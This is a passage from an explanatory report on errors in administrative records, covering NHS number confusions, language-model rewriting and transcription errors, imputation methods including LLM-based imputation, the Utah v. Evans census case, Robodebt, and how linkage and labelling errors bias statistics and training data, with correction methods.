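Duplicates often arise when a practice fails to find a new patient's existing number and requests another. PCSE's *About Duplicates* describes a case in which a parent was able to move children without social services receiving an alert, because the safeguarding flags were attached to the original number. When PCSE confirms that two numbers belong to the same person, it asks the National Back Office, the team that corrects the central database, to merge them. The Back Office keeps one number, and PCSE's *Duplicate NHS numbers* explains that nobody can use the other again. The practice then combines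 the clinical notes in its own system.

Confusions take far more work. PCSE's *About Confusions* gives the example of a receptionist in Manchester who searched for a new patient by name and birth date and chose the first result, a Birmingham man with the same details. The practice discovered the mistake after the patient received a prescription for asthma, a condition the patient did not have. PCSE's *Confusions* sets out the repair:

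1. PCSE contacts every practice involved, and the practices may have to ask their patients for previous addresses and other details.
2. PCSE passes the case to the National Back Office, which may also consult the Home Office if a patient is an immigrant.
3. The Back Office corrects the central record of each patient.
4. Each practice goes through its own notes, removes those that belong to the other patient and sends them back.

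This typically takes ten weeks, or longer if a patient is hard to reach. The Back Office can hide wrong data instead of deleting it. In NHS Digital's *Confusion case study 3*, the Back Office gave a child born in Italy a new number and hid the child's details on the older record. But hidden data can come back. In one of PCSE's cases, a Leicester practice registered a patient under the wrong number again four hours after the Back Office had separated the two records, and each patient's notes went to the other's doctor.

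Some practice software looks for signs that two patients have been mixed up. Cegedim Healthcare's *Key Discrepancies*, a help page for one such program, tells staff to disconnect a record from the central database if the two disagree on birth date or gender, and to keep it disconnected until the Back Office resolves the case. This should prevent the kind of overwriting that happened to the twins' hospital records. It can't detect a mix-up between people of the same sex with the same birth date, such as same-sex twins or the two men in PCSE's example.

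### When a language model rewrites an entry

Rewriting changes the wording of an entry without joining it to another. The simplest form is standardising, such as turning "St" into "Street". A conventional rule for this changes only the address column, but a language model that returns a corrected row rewrites the whole row, so it can alter fields nobody asked it to change. It might turn Martha into Marta, which would correct the hospital's misspelt entry but introduce an error for a woman who really is called Martha.

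Even at the Home Office's low rate of 0.02%, such changes would alter 12,000 records in a register of 60 million people, and most of the altered values would look valid. An office can avoid much of this risk by asking the model for a list of conversions, such as the occupation code for each distinct job title, and using ordinary software to apply the list to one column. A clerk could check a list of a few thousand job titles, but not 60 million rows.

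Summaries are harder to check because even a good summary differs from the original. If a note on Marta's benefit file reads "Claimant says her employer has cut her hours; payslips requested", a model might drop both "claimant says" and the request for payslips. If the summary replaces the note, the next caseworker can't tell that anything is missing.

Transcription tools combine several of these steps. They turn a recorded conversation into text and often draft a case note from it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, found 85 local authorities using them in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the Christian campaign group CARE. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to the legal advice organisation CASCAIDr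 (2026). The tools' errors included false warnings in official records that a person had suicidal thoughts.

Interviews can show that such errors reach case files, but not how often. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the people interviewed held widely varying views on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for oversight. Many valued the time the tools saved, and the Institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people in their care. The councils' own evaluations tended to measure efficiency, which would not reveal a false warning. To find an error rate, an authority would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count the statements that nobody made.

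For now, checking the note falls to the social worker, who remains fully accountable for it despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). Someone who was in the room can spot an invented warning if she reads the draft soon afterwards. A colleague who takes over the case a year later can't, because a case note is often the only account of a conversation, while a misspelt surname can usually be checked against other records. Keeping the recording would preserve the original, but it would mean storing hours of families' most private conversations. Without the recording, a false warning can also spread within the file. If a later tool summarises the earlier notes, it will repeat the warning as part of the person's history, and a reader may take the two entries as confirming each other.

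## Filling in missing values

An imputed value is an estimate, unlike a summary of a case note, which starts from something a caseworker wrote. Statistics offices mostly impute with conventional software and have good ways of checking the results. The evidence on imputation with language models is newer and comes from opinion surveys and voter files, not live registers.

### Finding the wrong field

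Some gaps appear during editing, when a record fails a rule and the office has to replace a value. A rule usually involves several fields, and its failure doesn't show which one is wrong. The standard solution is the Fellegi–Holt principle of 1976, which is to change the fewest fields needed for the record to pass every rule.

Suppose a household form lists a nine-year-old who is single and is the householder's spouse. The office has two rules: nobody under 16 is married, and a spouse must be married. The record fails only the second rule, but changing "single" to "married" would make it fail the first. Fellegi and Holt's solution was to first work out which further rules follow from the stated ones. Here, the two rules together imply that nobody under 16 is a spouse. The record fails both this rule and the second one, and the only field they share is the relationship to the householder.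 Changing that field, perhaps to "child", repairs the record.

The principle assumes that errors are rare. If each field is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, an error in the relationship field alone is about 50 times as likely as errors in both the age and the marital status. Election officials in West Bengal, by contrast, treated a failed rule as a reason to doubt the voter instead of a single field.

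When a language model corrects records directly, there is no guarantee that it changes as little as possible or that the corrected records pass the rules. It is safer to have the model help write the rules. Siglaugsson's *Using Large Language Models to Streamline and Enhance R&D Surveys* describes a plan at Statistics Iceland to turn the EU statistics office's written guidance into structured rules. Experts would approve each rule before ordinary software applied it. The plan covers surveys of research spending, not records about people, and has no results yet.

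### Why the value is missing

Suppose a file covers 1,000 hospital patients, 600 in ethnic group A and 400 in group B, and the ethnicity field is blank for 300 of them. The best way to fill the blanks depends on why they are there. Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, use the standard division into three kinds:

- The blanks are unrelated to anything, as when a scanner skips random pages. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".
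- Recorded data explain the blanks. One hospital may often skip the question, for example, and the file shows which hospital treated each patient. The confusing name for this is "missing at random".
- The blanks depend on the missing value itself. People in group B may leave the question blank because they fear what the office will do with the answer. This is "missing not at random".

| Why 300 values are missing | Values still on file | Share of A among them |
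|---|---|---|
| A scanner skipped random pages | 420 A, 280 B | 60% |
| One of two hospitals often skips the question | 480 A, 220 B | 69% |
| Only people in group B leave it blank | 600 A, 100 B | 86% |

In the second row, each hospital treated 500 patients. Group A makes up 80% of patients at the careful hospital and 40% at the other, which has all the blanks. If the office fills the 300 blanks using that hospital's proportions, about 120 go to group A and the group's total comes back to 600. The Scottish researchers who divided blanks by age and sex relied on the same assumption, that recorded data explain the gaps.

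The file alone cannot rule out the third kind, because the evidence would be the missing values themselves. The office would need another source, or would have to ask some of the people whose values are missing.

### From the likeliest value to multiple imputation

The simplest method fills every gap with the most likely value. Suppose a file of 1,000 people has 300 blanks that occur at random, and the known values split 60/40 between groups A and B. This method puts all 300 blanks in A, so the file shows 720 people in A and 280 in B, a 72/28 split. Drawing each missing value at random, with a 60% chance of A, brings the split back to about 60/40. But random draws are right for only 52% of the blanks (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% for the most likely value, so they make the totals more accurate and the individual records less accurate.

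Among the more refined methods, donor imputation copies the value from a similar record. Statisticians call it hot-deck imputation when the donor comes from the same file. The values are realistic because they belong to real people, but the method needs enough similar records. Regression imputation uses an equation to predict the missing value from other fields, such as income from age, occupation and hours. The predictions vary too little because everyone with the same age, occupation and hours gets the same income, so the software should add random variation. Predictive mean matching combines the two methods by using the equation to find people with similar predicted values, then copying the actual value of one of them.

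Each of these methods can produce a single completed file, but an analyst who treats that file as real data will be too sure of the results. Multiple imputation therefore fills the gaps several times with different random draws, and the analyst calculates the result separately for each completed file. Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin, combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the separate ones, and its variance is

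T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

where m is the number of completed files. W is the average variance within a file, which measures ordinary sampling uncertainty. B is the variance of the estimates between files, which measures the uncertainty about the missing values.

Suppose the 1,000 people are a random sample, and the share of group A in five completed files is 60%, 61%, 59%, 61% and 59%. The estimate is 60%. In squared percentage points, W is 2.4 and B is 1.0, so T is 2.4 + 1.2 × 1.0 = 3.6. The standard error is the square root of T, 1.9 points. A single completed file would give 1.5 points, as if all 1,000 people had answered. The 700 real answers alone would also give about 1.9, so multiple imputation hasn't added any information.

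### Asking a language model

To fill in a missing value with a language model, software writes out the person's other fields as text, adds the missing question with its possible answers, and asks the model to choose one. Some systems send a batch of rows at once. The software in *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) gives the model three attempts to return a properly structured table and uses a fixed method if all three fail.

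A model that always gives its single best guess recreates the 72/28 problem. Holtdirk and colleagues compared 84 setups and chose one that shows the model up to 100 similar people with known answers and asks it for the probability of each possible answer. The software then draws the imputed value at random according to those probabilities.

They tested this on 140 questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, they took 500 people who had answered it, deleted half the answers in various patterns, and had each method fill them in. They then estimated how strongly the answers were related to political ideology. The table shows how often the 95% confidence interval contained the figure from the full survey data, which should happen about 95% of the time if the method is sound.

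| Method | Blanks unrelated to anything | Blanks explained by recorded data | Blanks that depend on the missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation with predictive mean matching | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, 100 examples | 84.3% | 78.2% | 84.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |
| Leaving out people with blanks | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |

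With 100 examples, gpt-oss-120b, a large OpenAI model that anyone can download, made estimates about as accurate as those from predictive mean matching. But its confidence intervals were 16% to 27% narrower and missed the true figure more often. Leaving out people with missing values gave intervals that missed the true figure slightly less often than those of the best language model in the table, but somewhat less accurate estimates.

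Lost variance does not explain all of the misses. Holtdirk and colleagues repeated the test 100 times on two questions with Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, and found that the intervals were wide enough but the estimates were biased.

The language models' results also depended on the subject. Predictive mean matching scored at least 86% on all 14 surveys, while gpt-oss-120b fell to 76% and Qwen3-30B to 50%. The lowest scores came from surveys about race in America and about gender and leadership. This may be because a group stereotype is especially likely to replace a person's own view on those subjects, although the study did not test that explanation directly. On two German election surveys, gpt-oss-120b scored 78% and predictive mean matching at least 96%.

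A different method would have come first if the methods had been judged by how many individual answers they got right. MICE Forest, a machine-learning version of multiple imputation, had the best scores for individual answers on two of the three kinds of blanks, but its intervals contained the true figure only 73% to 85% of the time. This limitation of individual scores also weakens the best evidence in favour of language models. Holtdirk and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Lee in which models fine-tuned on survey data predicted answers better than predictive mean matching, but that study did not check distributions or uncertainty.

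These tests removed half the answers, far more than are missing from most registers, and did not include the strongest commercial models. The computing required is another obstacle. One run with gpt-oss-120b took about 15 minutes on data-centre processors, while the conventional methods took one to seven seconds on an ordinary machine.

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) proposes that a model's uncertainty should grow with the amount of missing information. An office could test this by asking the model for Marta's occupation several times, then removing her age and address from the prompt and asking again. If the guesses vary no more than before, the model is probably overconfident.

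### Guessing ethnicity from a name

In the United States, the usual way to fill in a missing ethnicity is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables of surnames with figures on where each group lives. For each group, the software multiplies the share of people with a citizen's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's members who live in the citizen's area. It then scales the results to add up to 100%.

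Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and that a county is home to 0.1% of the country's White people and 0.4% of its Black people. BISG multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.06% for White and 0.16% for Black, so a resident with that surname has a 73% chance of being Black. In a county with those two population shares reversed, the products are 0.24% and 0.04%, and the same person has an 86% chance of being White. BISG therefore tends to label Black people in mostly White neighbourhoods as White.

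In the Florida voter file, standard BISG, which uses only surname and county, scored 68.2%, and a version that also uses first and middle names scored 78.0%. Dasanaike's best language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 83.8% with the full name and county, and 82.8% without the county. The table shows the share of each group that the two stronger methods identified correctly.

| Voters | Gemini 3.0 Flash | BISG with first and middle names |
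|---|---|---|
| White | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Black | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| Hispanic | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Asian | 72.8% | 60.4% |

The sample contained equal numbers from each group, unlike a real electorate. In a population that was 70% White and 10% each of the others, the same hit rates would give overall scores of 86.6% and 86.1%, so the model would lead by only half a percentage point. It would still identify many more Black and Asian voters correctly. Other models did worse. Of the 35 that Dasanaike tested, only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, beat the stronger version of BISG in all four states.

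Some models exaggerate the size of the majority group, as happens when every gap is filled with the most likely value. GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning labelled 91% of a sample as White when only a quarter of the people in it were. Accuracy also depends on how distinctive a group's names are. In Lebanon, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly identified the religious sect of 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics.

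Errors in individual guesses can cancel out in a total. Gemini guessed the religion of voters on India's rolls, and the resulting share for each religion differed from the census by an average of 0.3 percentage points. Comparisons between groups are harder because they are biased if the errors are related to what the analyst is studying. For example, BISG, which predicts race from surname and location, tends to label Black voters in richer areas as White. The language model nearly halved this tendency in three states, but made no improvement for Hispanic voters.

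Multiple imputation did not solve this problem. Dasanaike trained a classifier on a language model's labels and drew repeatedly from the classifier's probabilities. The resulting intervals contained the true racial gap in five of twelve comparisons of turnout and income and in none of six comparisons of party registration. Rubin's rules measure how much the draws differ, so they can't reveal an error that all the draws share.

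### Checking imputed values

As a basic check, an office can hide values it already knows, impute them and compare the results with the originals. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) did this on 42 datasets with 11 patterns of hidden values. It tested models built for tables, not language models. The patterns matter because hiding values at random tests only the easiest kind of missingness. Real blanks often occur in records with other errors, as Harron and colleagues found with ethnicity, so a method may do worse on real gaps than on test ones.

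An office needs separate scores for single values and for totals. For single values, it can count how many the method got right or, for amounts such as income, measure the typical size of the error. For totals, it needs to check whether the errors lean in one direction and whether the completed column has the same spread as the true values. On the hidden values in the 60/40 example, random draws would fail on single values but pass on totals.

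*Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) scored imputed answers about disaster preparedness on the size and direction of their errors. The study also set some simple checks in advance. Repeated imputations had to differ from one another, no value could fall outside the permitted range, and every answer that the researchers had not deleted had to stay the same. The last check would also catch a language model that changed fields it was not asked to fill in.

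The office should also flag every imputed value in the register and record the method and date. Otherwise a caseworker can't tell an estimate from something the person reported, and a model trained on the column will learn from earlier estimates as if people had reported them.

Published imputation rates show how much of a file consists of estimates. According to *Alternative formulas for synthetic dual system estimation in the 2000 census* (2008), 0.43% of the people in the 2000 US census count were imputed at addresses where the Census Bureau did not know how many people lived, up from 0.02% in 1990. Another 1.68% were imputed because the Bureau knew the number of people but too little else about them. *The Quality of the 2020 Census* (2021) reports that the share of occupied homes for which the Bureau had to impute the number of residents fell from 0.28% in 2010 to 0.06% in 2020. State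 rates are worth publishing too, because even when the national rate is low, imputation can change a result if the imputed people are unevenly spread.

### A census estimate that moved a seat in Congress

Filling in missing values in the 2000 census moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Utah to North Carolina, which led to the Supreme Court case Utah v. Evans (2002). According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, Census Bureau staff sometimes could not establish, even after several visits, whether an address was a home, whether anyone lived there, or how many people did. The Bureau then copied the answer from the nearest home of the same type that had also not posted back a form. This conventional method, called hot-deck imputation, added 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the population. The seat moved because the method raised North Carolina's count by 0.4% but Utah's by only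 0.2%.

Utah argued that the law banned sampling for the division of seats and that the Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration". The Court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that sampling means setting out to count only part of the population, whereas the Bureau had tried to count everyone and estimated only what it could not find out. The government compared the Bureau to a librarian who counts every book and then uses the gaps on the shelves to estimate how many are missing. Justice O'Connor thought the ban did cover the Bureau's method, because imputation, like sampling, uses information about part of a population to draw conclusions about the whole.

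Utah's preferred method, counting nobody at each doubtful address, was also an estimate. It imputed zero for all of them, so the total was certain to be too low if any of the homes were occupied. Copying a neighbour's count must also have given the wrong number for many households, but the dispute was about state totals, where errors in opposite directions could cancel out.

### Robodebt

In Australia, the government used an estimate to decide what individual people owed. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services demanded money from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings while on benefits. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no language model. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps:

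1. Take the person's annual pay from tax office records.
2. Divide it equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the result with the earnings the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. Invite the person to provide evidence against any apparent under-reporting.
5. If the person doesn't disprove it, demand repayment.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, A$26,000 in all. She then lost her job and claimed benefit for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her pay over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. Assume, for illustration, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. The department would then demand A$425 for each of those fortnights, or A$5,525. With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill would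 be about A$6,080, although she owed nothing.

The average gives her annual income correctly but is wrong for all 26 fortnights. It is A$1,000 too low in the first half of the year and A$1,000 too high in the second. These errors cancel out in the annual total, but not in the debt, because she was not claiming benefit in the fortnights when she earned more than the average.

Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to concede that the scheme was unlawful, had a similar year, working full-time for six months and then claiming a student benefit. Peter Whiteford analysed benefit records for the Royal Commission into the scheme. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation), he reports that very few claimants with earnings had stable incomes over the year. The share was under 3% for youth payments, about 5% for unemployment and student benefits,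 and 5% to 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

A language model could produce a more realistic pay history than a flat average, perhaps with some busy fortnights and some with no work. That might help a study of casual work, but it still wouldn't be evidence of what a particular claimant earned in a particular fortnight.

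The department usually had the earnings each claimant had reported for each fortnight, so it was replacing recorded values rather than filling gaps. An annual total that exceeds the reported earnings doesn't show that a report is wrong, since the woman in the example earned all her money before she claimed. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had used such differences in earlier years to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review, and staff could ask employers for details of pay. The department could have used those files to test its method by averaging the pay of people whose fortnightly pay was known and counting the false debts that resulted.

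By late January 2017, 99,404 of the people reviewed under the online version (76%) had debts based on averaging. By comparison, imputation supplied 0.4% of the count in the 2000 census. The department already had a warning from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. According to extracts published in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded that, based on those results, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

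The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

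The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that departments make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts, and give the people affected a clear way to seek a review. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, with the first payments due between October 2026 and March 2027.

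## How the errors bias statistics and training data

Robodebt's errors cancelled out in each claimant's annual income. Researchers who link files usually want something other than a total, such as how pay varies with schooling. Random errors do not cancel out there, and they make the relationship look weaker than it is. Systematic errors can make it look weaker, stronger or reversed. The evidence on linkage in this section comes from conventional software, and some of the evidence on wrong labels comes from language models.

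### How false matches flatten a relationship

Suppose a researcher takes years of schooling from an education file and pay from a tax file. Half the people had 11 years of schooling and earn £25,000 on average. The other half had 16 years and earn £35,000, so each extra year goes with £2,000 more pay.

Now suppose the software links 90% of people to their own tax record and 10% to a random stranger's. The strangers earn £30,000 on average, whatever the schooling of the person they are linked to. The longer-schooled group then appears to earn 0.9 × £35,000 + 0.1 × £30,000 = £34,500, and the other group £25,500. The measured gap shrinks from £10,000 to £9,000, and the estimated gain from an extra year of schooling falls from £2,000 to £1,800.

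The general result takes two lines. Let x be schooling, y pay and λ the share of links that are correct. The true slope is β = cov(x, y) / var(x). A random stranger's pay has no relationship with x, so for the linked pay y*,

cov(x, y*) = λ × cov(x, y) + (1 − λ) × 0

and dividing by var(x) gives a slope of λβ. Neter, Maynes and Ramanathan published the classic analysis in *The Effect of Mismatching on the Measurement of Response Errors* (1965). The correlation shrinks by the same factor, and a bigger file doesn't help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number.

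A researcher who knows λ can correct the estimate by dividing by it, so £1,800 becomes £1,800 / 0.9 = £2,000. Lahiri and Larsen, in *Regression Analysis with Linked Data* (2005), used a separate set of match probabilities for each link. Suppose a woman had 16 years of schooling, and the tax record linked to her has an 80% chance of being hers and a 20% chance of belonging to a man who had 11. Their method regresses the pay in that record on 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 11 = 15 years of schooling. Chambers, in *Regression Analysis of Probability-Linked Data* (2009), simplified this by assuming that, within a block, every link is equally likely to be correct and every wrong partner is equally likely. An office then needs only one λ per block, which it can estimate by auditing a sample of links.

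These corrections depend on accurate probabilities. If the software estimates λ at 0.97 when the true value is 0.9, the corrected slope is £1,856. Such an error is realistic, since fastLink substantially underestimated its false matches when two files had few people in common.

Wrong links are also rarely random. If the software blocks on district, a wrongly linked person lives nearby and probably has similar schooling and pay. If differences between districts account for a quarter of the variation in schooling, and an extra year of schooling is worth £2,000 in pay both within and between districts, the estimated slope falls only to £1,850. Dividing by 0.9, which would correct for random errors in 10% of links, then gives £2,056, slightly too high.

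### Errors with a pattern

Missed matches do less harm when they are random, because they only leave fewer people to study. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* (Harron, Doidge and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what can happen when they aren't, in which a mother's record is harder to link to her baby's if she smokes, and also if the baby has a low birthweight. Small babies of smokers are then the most likely to be missing from the linked file, and smoking can appear to protect against low birthweight.

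The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Mother and baby | Babies | Share linked | Linked babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, low birthweight | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Smoker, normal birthweight | 1,800 | 85% | 1,530 |
| Non-smoker, low birthweight | 400 | 85% | 340 |
| Non-smoker, normal birthweight | 7,600 | 95% | 7,220 |

In truth, 10% of smokers' babies and 5% of non-smokers' babies are small. In the linked file, the figures are 3.8% and 4.5%, so smoking looks protective, even though the software linked 91.5% of all babies. If the software had instead linked 85% of smokers' babies regardless of weight, the figures would be 10% and 4.5%, and smoking would look slightly more harmful than it is.

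Harron and colleagues also checked a real linkage of English hospital records for mothers and babies, which used fixed rules and probabilistic matching. They identified the right mother for 72,817 babies using the maternity systems of 15 obstetric units, which held the NHS numbers of both mother and baby. The software had linked 636 of these babies to the wrong mother and left 297 without one, an error rate of 1.3%.

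Based on the published counts, the error rate was 7.4% for twins and other multiple births and 1.1% for single babies. The software also made more errors on incomplete records. Nearly two-thirds of the babies linked to the wrong mother had no recorded birthweight, compared with 12% of those linked to the right one. A study of all births could probably ignore errors on this scale, but a study of twins would need to account for them because about 6% of its links would be wrong.

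### When a missing link counts as an answer

Researchers sometimes infer an outcome from whether a record has a link. If they treat every patient without a link to a death register as alive, a missed match leaves out a death and a false match can add one that didn't happen. Doidge and Harron (2019) point out in *Reflections on modern methods* that these errors push the estimated death rate in opposite directions.

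Here is what that does to three invented groups of 100,000 people.

| True deaths | Missed matches | Living people linked to a death | Deaths in the linked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 98 (0.1%) | 2,018 |
| 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 98 (0.1%) | 1,858 |
| 200 | 8 (4%) | 100 (0.1%) | 292 |

The first total is almost right, although the file has the wrong answer for 178 people. The second group is just as likely to die as the first but appears 8% less likely to, because its records are harder to link. Gaps like this between groups are common. Deaths are rare in the third group, so the same low rate of false matches inflates its death count by nearly half. Doidge and Harron note that, for this reason, studies of rare conditions can be more sensitive to linkage error.

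Some errors leave a count correct. If the software links a dead man to another dead man's entry, he still counts as dead, though the date may be wrong. Other errors change who is in the study. A researcher comparing two clinics might leave out patients who used both, but if the software fails to match some of those patients' records, they stay in the study and are counted once at each clinic.

### Errors as training labels

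Government offices also use linked files to train models that predict, for instance, which patients will return to hospital or which claims are fraudulent. The model learns from past cases labelled with their outcomes, so a record error gives it a wrong label.

When linkage misses an event, the person is wrongly labelled negative in the training data. If linkage finds a share r of the true events and misses the rest at random, a well-fitted model predicts r times the true risk. This is easy to correct when r is the same for everyone. But suppose two groups both have a 10% risk of returning to hospital, and linkage finds 96% of the returns in one and 88% in the other. The model predicts 9.6% and 8.8%. If the hospital offers extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 9%, nobody in the second group gets it.

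A false match can put a wrong positive label in a fraud model's training data. The false match between Marta Nowak and the stranger made the stranger look like someone hiding a salary, which is what a fraud model is trained to detect. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claimants are hiding income, and false matches make 0.5% of the honest ones appear to be. About 495 of the 1,495 positive labels, or one in three, are then wrong. People with common names are falsely matched more often, so the model may learn to treat other traits those people share as signs of fraud.

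A model trained on imputed values learns the imputer's assumptions. Suppose an office filled 30% of an ethnicity column with a rule based on name and neighbourhood, and the rule was right 60% of the time. A new model trained on the column reproduces the rule perfectly and is right for 70% of the people who reported their ethnicity. Scored against the column, it appears to be 79% accurate, but its real accuracy is 67%.

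Testing may not expose the problem, because offices usually test a model on cases held back from the same file, and those cases contain the same errors. If the linkage missed a death record, the test marks a model wrong for correctly predicting that death.

Most experiments on wrong labels have used pictures, not linked records. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. The model still got more than 90% right, which suggests that training can tolerate errors without a pattern if there is enough data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. They calculated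 that if such errors were slightly more common, correcting them would reverse the ranking of some models. Neither experiment copied the way linkage errors cluster in people who move house or change their names, so the results are probably too optimistic for registers.

### Conclusions drawn from a language model's labels

Researchers now often ask a language model to label thousands of documents and then analyse the labels as if people had assigned them. Suppose an office wants to know the share of files in two regions where missing paperwork led to a refused claim, and the true share is 20% in both. The model misses 10% of the real cases in each region. It also wrongly counts 5% of the other files as cases in region A and 10% in region B, perhaps because caseworkers in B write longer notes.

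The model is then 94% accurate in A and 90% accurate in B, but its output gives 22% for A and 26% for B. With 5,000 files from each region, chance would almost never produce a gap that large, so the office would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist.

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors by language models lead to wrong statistical conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported. The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, and small models for about half. The wrong conclusions included finding an effect that wasn't there, missing a real one, getting its direction wrong and badly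 misjudging its size. More accurate models reduced the risk but did not remove it, and it was greatest for results near the threshold of statistical significance.

The choice of model and the wording of the prompt could also change the result. Baumann and colleagues could make almost anything look statistically significant by using a few models and a handful of rephrased prompts. Administrative files may be easier or harder to label than the texts in those studies, and newer models should make fewer errors, but a researcher still can't tell from the labels alone which conclusions are wrong.

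### Correcting the labels with a gold sample

The remedy is to have people check a small random sample and use it to correct the large set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues set out a general version in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023). For a simple share, the formula is:

corrected share = model's share in the large set + average of (true answer − model's answer) in the gold sample

In region B, the model flags missing paperwork in 26% of the 5,000 files. Staff read another 400 files, drawn at random, and find missing paperwork in 20% of them, while the model flags it in 26% of the same 400. The correction is therefore −6 points, which lowers the region's estimated share from 26% to 20%.

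The staff could have reported their own 20% without using the model at all. Its labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise, and that depends on how often the model and the staff disagree. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

var(model's answers) / 5,000 + var(true answer − model's answer) / 400

The staff's reading alone has a standard error of 2.0 points. For the corrected share, the results are:

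| Files on which model and staff disagree | Standard error of corrected share | Files staff would have to read to match it without the model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9 points | about 1,950 |
| 10% | 1.7 points | about 570 |
| 30% | 2.8 points | about 200 |

Adding a very good model's labels to 400 human readings makes an estimate about as precise as nearly 2,000 readings would alone, but adding a poor model's labels makes it less precise than using the 400 readings alone. *PPI++*, a 2023 refinement of this method by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, avoids this loss by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less useful, down to zero.

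Design-based supervised learning applies the same idea to each file, so that researchers can run an ordinary regression afterwards. Egami, Hinck and colleagues introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), after finding that labels with 80% to 90% accuracy could still cause substantial bias. The corrected value for a file is

model's label + (true answer − model's label) / π

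if someone has read the file, where π is the chance that it was picked for reading. Otherwise it is just the model's label. Suppose π is 8%, the model answers yes (1) and the reader finds that the true answer is no (0). The corrected value is 1 − 1/0.08 = −11.5. As a description of one file this is absurd, but the file stands in for the errors in about a dozen files that nobody read, and the average comes out right.

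Dividing by π also lets an office read some kinds of files at a higher rate than others. It might read half of the doubtful files and 2% of the clear ones, as long as it records both rates.

### What a gold sample cannot repair

Both methods work however bad the model is, even if its errors aren't random. They require a gold sample drawn so that every file has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and they assume the answers in that sample are correct.

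Records about people often break the first condition. If an office finds the true answers by writing to people, most replies come from those whose addresses are up to date. The correction then fits people with good records, although the errors are concentrated among the others.

The second condition fails when the checkers see only the same bad record that the software used. A clerk comparing Marta Nowak's tax entry with Marta Hughes's benefit entry may well reject the link, just as the software did. The correction would then be zero, and the missed match would stay in the statistics. A better gold sample needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as a marriage certificate or an identity number.

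Rare errors are also hard to detect by sampling. If one living person in 1,000 is falsely linked to a death, a random sample of 400 will usually contain no such case, and the office will conclude there is nothing to correct. It would have to read about 10,000 records to find ten false links. Sampling more links with middling scores would help, but not if the software gave its false links high scores.

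A small sample also limits what the office can detect. If staff read 400 files in each of the two regions, the corrected figures would no longer show a false gap, but they would miss a real gap of four points about half the time. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, common correction methods likewise reduced false findings but missed more real effects, so they did little to reduce the overall risk of a wrong conclusion.

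These methods correct the statistics but not the individual records. After the correction, the share for region B is right, but about 500 of its 5,000 files still carry the wrong label. An office that later uses those labels to decide individual claims does not benefit from the correction.

### Records that confirm themselves

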